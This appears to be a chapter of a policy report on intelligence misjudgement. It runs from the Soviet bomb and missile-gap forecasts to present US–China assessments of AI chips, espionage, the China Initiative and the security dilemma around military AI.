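American analysts made the opposite error about the atomic bomb. In October 1946 they expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest by which a bomb was "remotely possible", according to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets exploded their first bomb five days later.

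In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) blames a general failure to piece the evidence together more than any single mistake. As part of that failure, analysts put too much trust in pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore, and in Western restrictions on exports of equipment for processing it. They also judged Soviet progress by the speed of the American project, although the Soviets had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

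Better evidence was available from a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, who reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this did not fit their figures for Soviet ore, but they did not change those figures.

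Wartime spying also helped the Soviets build the bomb they tested, which may have been very similar to the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki, according to Lobner in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*. The analysts knew the Soviets had spied on the American project but thought the shortage of ore cancelled out any benefit.

American assessments now treat advanced chips as the scarce material that holds a rival back, much as they once treated uranium. The evidence is better this time, because PLA tenders and Chinese companies' purchases point to a real shortage. But smuggled chips, data centres abroad and stolen training methods could leave China with more usable computing power than outsiders count. Analysts should not dismiss signs of this just because they contradict the official figure for chips.

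### Pressures to overstate and understate

People often think that intelligence agencies fear missing a threat more than exaggerating one, and the two Soviet cases offer some support for this. In late 1950, the government abolished the CIA office responsible for the bomb forecast. Investigators had found many faults with the office, but Steury writes that the missed test was the most important of the specific ones. Edward Proctor, the main author of the missile forecast of February 1960, received commendations for it and later ran the CIA's analysis directorate. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Proctor also led the task force that helped to correct the error.

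At a Senate hearing in January 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles presented a new missile forecast that was less alarming than earlier ones. Its figure for 1961 was still at least 35 times too high, but senators questioned him harshly about the reduction and why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat. According to the CIA history, the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates.

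**Budgets.** The US armed services expected intelligence estimates to affect their share of defence spending. The CIA history found that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, forecast about 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which were competing for the same money and so had an interest in a low number, forecast about 50, which was much closer to the truth. A service's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not show whether the claim is wrong.

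AI companies and security firms also have clear motives to exaggerate. Gladstone AI sells advice on the dangers it describes, and Anthropic accuses competitors of distillation while arguing for restrictions on them. No public document shows either company changing a finding for that reason. Government auditors could check Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts against its records.

**Secrecy.** In 1960 the Air Force briefed the other agencies on a list of suspected missile sites but at first withheld the data behind it. When a joint committee examined about 95 possible locations, it confirmed only one, the test range everyone already knew about. Secrecy still lets weak claims spread. For example, Mahmood's testimony about regular thefts of model weights rested only on Gladstone's study.

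**Diplomacy and trade.** President Eisenhower stopped spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the missile controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. The pause prolonged an exaggerated estimate of Soviet missiles by cutting off the photographs that could have corrected it, even though diplomacy might be expected to soften estimates.

Similar pressures may explain the gap in the 2026 threat assessment's coverage of the PLA's use of AI, and the reported blocking of CAISI evaluations. The assessment came out a few months after the Busan agreement. Neither the gap nor the blocking has a public explanation, so trade talks are only one possibility.

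Companies that sell chips have an interest in low estimates of smuggling. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) links to a Bloomberg report from November that Nvidia had intervened in an American investigation of chip smuggling. Whether Nvidia helped or hindered the investigators, a seller was involved in a case that affects the government's understanding of smuggling.

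### The case against overreaction

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote the CSET article after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security information. China denied the espionage allegations.

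Hannas and Chang argue that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not evidence that technology was stolen or that export controls failed. Spying, smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct can overlap, but each requires different evidence and a different remedy. If officials treat them as the same, they may punish the wrong people and impose burdens that make nobody safer. For example, tighter limits on chip sales would do little to protect an executive from a spy.

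On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. OpenAI had linked opposition to data centres to Chinese influence campaigns, but that does not prove that the campaigns changed anyone's vote. People who live near these sites have their own reasons to worry about electricity prices, water and noise, as Escobar's constituents in El Paso do.

The article also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing an allegation because it suits somebody politically. Interested parties can use an unresolved case to support policies they already wanted, but the allegation may still be true. Hannas has also co-edited a book on how China acquires foreign technology, so he does not doubt that the threat exists.

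This advice is hard to follow because officials often have to act before an investigation ends. It makes sense to wait for proof before restricting a major industry, but much less so before taking minor precautions, such as warning executives about people who may be trying to recruit them.

### The China Initiative

The harm done by overreaction is easiest to see in the China Initiative, a programme the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft carried out for China. The Biden administration closed it. John C. Yang, who heads the civil rights organisation Asian Americans Advancing Justice, described the programme's record to the House Select Committee on China in June (*Testimony of John C. Yang*, 2026).

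He wrote that in 2020 a senior Justice Department official directed federal prosecutors in all 94 districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft. There was no apparent basis for thinking such crimes were happening in every district. This is the clearest recent evidence of pressure to overstate the threat, because prosecutors had to look for cases whether or not they had good leads.

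Almost 90 per cent of the defendants were of Asian descent, according to Yang's reading of the department's press releases. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against the trade-secret theft the programme was supposed to stop. Yang describes most of the others as paperwork cases, in which researchers had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The lack of charges under the Act does not establish this, since prosecutors can also charge spies under hacking or export laws.

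Yang also cites an older study of everyone charged under the act. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants from 1996 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. Defendants of Asian descent were also twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or receive only probation for a false statement. More theft for China's benefit might explain the increase in defendants of Chinese descent, but it is harder to explain the difference in outcomes that way. If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases should have failed at more similar rates.

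One such case began in 2014, before the initiative, when federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of using a stolen password to download information about dams. When investigators asked when she had last seen a former classmate from China, she said she thought it was 2011, but it was 2012. Prosecutors charged her with making a false statement and later dropped all charges, but the government still tried to fire her.

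*重启“中国行动计划”？美国终将作茧自缚* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites research by Princeton, Harvard and MIT scholars, published in an American scientific journal. The scholars found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that 2,621 left in 2021. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China probably also contributed. Still, when an experienced engineer leaves an AI developer for a Chinese competitor, the developer loses much of the knowledge that its security was meant to protect.

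Lawyers say that the China Initiative has resumed, though not under that name. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, who told a panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Most of the investigations had not led to charges. According to the Chinese commentary, Fisher said that officials now rely more on civil lawsuits, cancelled visas and questioning at the border. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, also reports that immigration lawyers and activists say the government has stepped up its targeting of Chinese researchers. These lawyers and activists are well placed to notice a change, but they mostly see people who need a lawyer, and they give no national figures.

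### The argument that the threat is understated

David Shedd, the former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, took the opposite view at the same June hearing. In his *Statement for the Record* (Shedd, 2026), he asked Congress to revive the China Initiative, increase penalties and protect AI model weights with "nuclear-level safeguards". In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement on Malign CCP Influence* (Moolenaar, 2026), the committee's chairman said that China's activities had grown in scale, intensity and sophistication over the past decade.

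Shedd's best argument is that American security services are organised to catch traditional spies. The FBI has decades of practice in spotting foreign officers who try to recruit officials, but less experience with partly Chinese-owned firms that make legal offers for technology start-ups. He wrote that many companies remain in denial about the threat. If he is right, convictions and publicly known thefts greatly understate what China has obtained.

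He also wanted Congress to change the legal definition of economic espionage. Two months later, a judge threw out Linwei Ding's economic espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Supporters of a broader law can cite the ruling to argue that the current one is too narrow, though opponents can reply that Ding's theft convictions stood, so the court could still punish him for the theft.

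Other parts of Shedd's case are weaker. He calls industrial espionage a key reason China's economy grew from $1.3 trillion in 2001 to nearly $21 trillion in 2025. But over the same period China also invested heavily, joined the world trading system and moved millions of people into factories, and the totals do not show how much of the growth came from theft. He also quotes a former attorney general's remark that companies affected by trade secret theft either know they have been compromised or don't. Applying this remark to every company would make a lack of evidence look like proof of well-hidden theft. The Air Force once used similar reasoning to explain why it could not find missile sites.

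Shedd and Yang agree that Chinese espionage is real but disagree about how widely to search for it. Yang told the committee to "use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Shedd's request for strong protection of model weights is compatible with this advice, because a site can limit everybody's access to the weights, regardless of ancestry. Reviving the China Initiative would conflict with it unless Congress also changed how prosecutors chose their cases.

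### How China assesses American AI

Chinese officials describe their worries about American AI in terms familiar to British and American officials. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published an article on six AI risks in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He wrote that such models could quickly find large numbers of software flaws and put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

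Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, so his argument rests on what the models can do. Britain's NCSC reasons similarly when it calls China the best equipped country for AI-powered attacks. Neither Chen nor the NCSC publishes much evidence of what the other side intends. Chen also left out China's own hacking. His first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern that a Western security chief would be less likely to put first.

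He does have some grounds for worrying about Mythos. Guo and Li, in the state newspaper Global Times, cite a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy the model for offensive cyber operations. A person close to the matter said it would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with actual operations.

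Chinese scholars have studied American policy in more detail. In Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), six researchers analyse NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security. They note that it orders intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI and tells the secretary of state to plan how to share the findings with allies. They conclude that the United States will come to use its assessments to label risks and mobilise other countries, as well as to inform officials in Washington.

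This is a fair reading of what the memorandum makes possible, though governments also share intelligence with allies simply because the allies need it. The researchers rely mostly on White House documents, American think tanks and Western newspapers, from which they can learn a great deal about how the United States runs its military AI. But their recommendations, such as more multilateral governance and open cooperation, closely match Beijing's official position, and scholars at a Chinese state university would be unwise to stray far from it.

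The Foreign Ministry's replies contain much less analysis. When the NCSC published its review in November, spokesperson Mao Ning accused Britain of putting the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). She called for new international rules under the United Nations but did not discuss any particular intrusion. The ministry's complaint about the CIA's briefings for AI companies was similarly general.

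The Chinese government's denials of spying are almost worthless as evidence, because any government would deny it whether or not it was guilty. Specific replies are more useful. For example, outsiders can partly test DeepSeek's explanation that its training data contained web pages generated by ChatGPT.

Chinese commentators can have commercial interests as well. Guo and Li quote Xiao Xinguang of the cyber security company Antiy, who said that Western countries want to keep their own ability to attack with AI while denying others the means to deter them. Alarm about American AI helps Antiy sell its products, just as alarm about Chinese AI helps American security firms sell theirs.

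### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one country's attempts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second responds by arming or protecting itself too, which alarms the first. This can happen even if neither wants a war, and it is most likely when each has trouble telling the other's defensive steps from preparations to attack.

A hardened military data centre is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. To an American official, its guards and shielding protect valuable models from theft. A Chinese officer might see them as protecting computers that would help choose targets in a war over Taiwan, and might expect to learn less about what American military AI can do. Models that find software flaws are even more ambiguous, because defenders use them to repair flaws and attackers use them to exploit flaws, and outsiders can rarely tell which a government intends.

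Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Chen treats American models as a threat although he alleges no attack, and Trump justified NSPM-11 partly by saying that competitors had kept building military AI. The Fudan researchers expect that if one country speeds up its use of military AI, others will feel pressure to catch up. They even see the memorandum's help with data centre security as part of a wider effort to tie AI companies to the military and intelligence agencies. The missile gap shows how a false alarm can contribute to an arms build-up. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, although it was probably already ahead.

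In 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its spies were stealing Western technology long before anyone proposed an SL5 data centre. American security measures cannot have caused either. Some of the two countries' actions are also hard to describe as defensive. Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American power and water networks would be useful mainly for disrupting them, and the NSA's reported work with Mythos is for offensive operations. Martin notes that leaked documents also appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. The two countries would still disagree over Taiwan even if each fully understood the other's data centres.

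So far, there is strong evidence of mutual suspicion between China and the United States, but only weak evidence that protective measures are driving an arms race. No public document shows China expanding a military AI programme because the United States protected a data centre. Such a link may still exist, because most of the American measures are recent and China would probably keep such a decision secret. PLA tenders for copies of particular American systems, or for ways to defeat newly hardened sites, would be good evidence of it.

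The Fudan researchers warn that, even without an arms race, an AI system could misread a minor incident in a crisis and officers might have little time to correct the mistake. Military AI has no established crisis channels like those for nuclear weapons. The two governments could set up a way to report military AI accidents without revealing where their models are or how they protect them.
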